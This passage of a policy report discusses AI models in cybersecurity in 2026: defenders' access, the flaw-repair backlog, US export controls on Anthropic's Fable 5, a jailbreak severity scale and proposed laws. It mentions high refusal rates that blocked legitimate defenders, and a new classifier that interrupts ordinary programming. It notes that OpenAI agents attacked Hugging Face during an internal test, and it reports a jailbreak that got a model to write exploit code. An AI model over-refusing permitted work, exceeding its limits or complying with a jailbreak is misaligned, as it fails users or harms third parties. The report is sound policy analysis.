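Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that even among large defenders, many met high refusal rates across the leading models. An error by OpenAI also disrupted some approved users' access, and OpenAI told them to reapply but did not guarantee that they would regain it.

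However, exclusion may matter less for finding flaws than Forrester suggests. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations used leading models to scan their public code. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in usage fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. They concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it, which agrees with AISI's research. Anthropic's price per million words or word fragments of input has also fallen, from $25 for Mythos Preview to $10 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

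Someone who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious has fewer alternatives, because public versions block that work and the models differ much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces some help for those with little money: $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

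### The growing repair backlog

A head start protects users only if someone fixes the flaws that defenders find. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its reports to open-source projects, and Openwall (2026), a security project, quoted its totals for May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a later count by VulnCheck of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported.

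| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| VulnCheck's later count | 5,083 | 217 | 4.3% |

Between the two counts, the number of reports grew by 3,487 and the number of fixes by 120, or about one fix for every 29 new reports. The comparison is rough because maintainers had little time to deal with the newest reports and sometimes repair flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also sent many findings directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives, which need no repair.

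Somebody usually has to check a report before it reaches a maintainer, and Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 (17%) of the 37,966 possible flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed.

VulnCheck doubted an earlier figure for that confirmation rate, 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate reports than fixed flaws. A withdrawn report may well have been wrong, but a duplicate can describe a real flaw that Anthropic had already counted, so it inflates the total without showing that the reviewers made a mistake. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding many duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard*.

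Companies that own their code can often patch it faster. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security, a product built on the public Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The British teams fixed every critical weakness they found. Open-source maintainers receive reports from many outsiders at once and often have no paid staff to handle them. Both maintainers and companies' security teams tell VulnCheck that the volume is overwhelming them.

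The unrepaired flaws are not yet public, which gives users some protection. That protection weakens as other developers release models that can find the same flaws. If restricted access keeps the flaws hidden for six months but repairing them takes a year, users are exposed for the remaining six months.

### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not immediately verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

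The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts this but argues that it gave an attacker nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

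Anthropic was defending its own product, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have little to check its argument against. Its account is at least consistent with Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), which reports that the order confused many AI and security specialists, who asked what made these models uniquely risky.

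The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks promptly.

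The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings depend on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what is already available automatically gets the lowest rating.

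By that standard, if Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have been no reason to withdraw a model. But the rule means that the same jailbreak becomes less serious as rival models improve. This is a reasonable way to measure the extra danger from one product, but the total danger could grow while every jailbreak receives a low score. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models that would be rated on it.

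### From forecasts to recorded attacks

Before 2025, officials mostly based their arguments on what AI might soon do. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety tests, and listed automatic discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities among the dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, but that more sophisticated uses were unlikely before 2025.

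Officials can now cite events such as GTG-1002's intrusions into real organisations, which lawmakers questioned Anthropic about at the congressional hearing in December 2025. The NCSC's warning a year later followed tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in every run. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes further cases, including a lone hacktivist with a new exploit, which few people would have expected based on the NCSC's 2024 assessment.

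The change is incomplete, however. The June order, the strongest action any government took against a released model, was a response to a demonstration by researchers, not to an attack. Zero Energy was also a test. Evidence of ability has therefore influenced policy at least as much as evidence of misuse. This is necessary for new models, because waiting for recorded attacks would mean waiting until someone had been harmed.

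On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new executive order that CyberScoop described as scaled back. It sets up a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle vulnerabilities, so it addresses the repair backlog as well as the models.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has focused on testing models and using them for defence. The government plans to extend its code-scanning project to more departments and to non-public code, because good benchmark scores do not guarantee that a model will find and fix real flaws.

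The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among those risks. Developers do not need official approval before releasing these models. The EU adopted the Act before any of the recorded attacks described here, so it too began as a response to possible misuse.

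### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares three American proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how early and how firmly the government would intervene:

| Proposal | Main difference for testing and release |
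|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

Under the MONITOR Act, a dispute like the one over Fable 5 would take place before customers depended on the model. But approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to such cases because its evaluators would already be inside the company, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

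Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the strongest current closed models in 2027, so the evaluators would start work too late to influence the release of models like GPT-6 Astra.

### The case against new rules

Opponents of a power to block models can point to the US government's June directive to suspend access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every developer, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Every developer's safeguards have some such weaknesses. A regulator that demanded perfect safeguards would keep useful tools from everyone, including defenders.

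National rules also do little about models that developers release in other countries. An approval requirement could delay an American model with strong safeguards while attackers download a Chinese one that hardly refuses anything. It is also unclear whether the harm so far justifies such rules. Garrity found only a modest effect on exploitation in the first half of 2026. Many of Anthropic's cases involved stolen passwords, and the remedy for those is better security at the victims rather than limits on models.

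Developers have also taken some precautions voluntarily. OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened the safeguards, and Anthropic had the US government and AISI test Fable's safeguards before launch. Both companies could drop these precautions if a competitor gained by skipping them, and their voluntary commitments do not bind other developers.

Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and says the June order met none of these conditions. The company may benefit from such a law, since large developers can afford an approval process more easily than small ones. But rejecting all three proposals would not keep the government out of release decisions, since it suspended Fable 5 without any of them, in a letter that took effect immediately.
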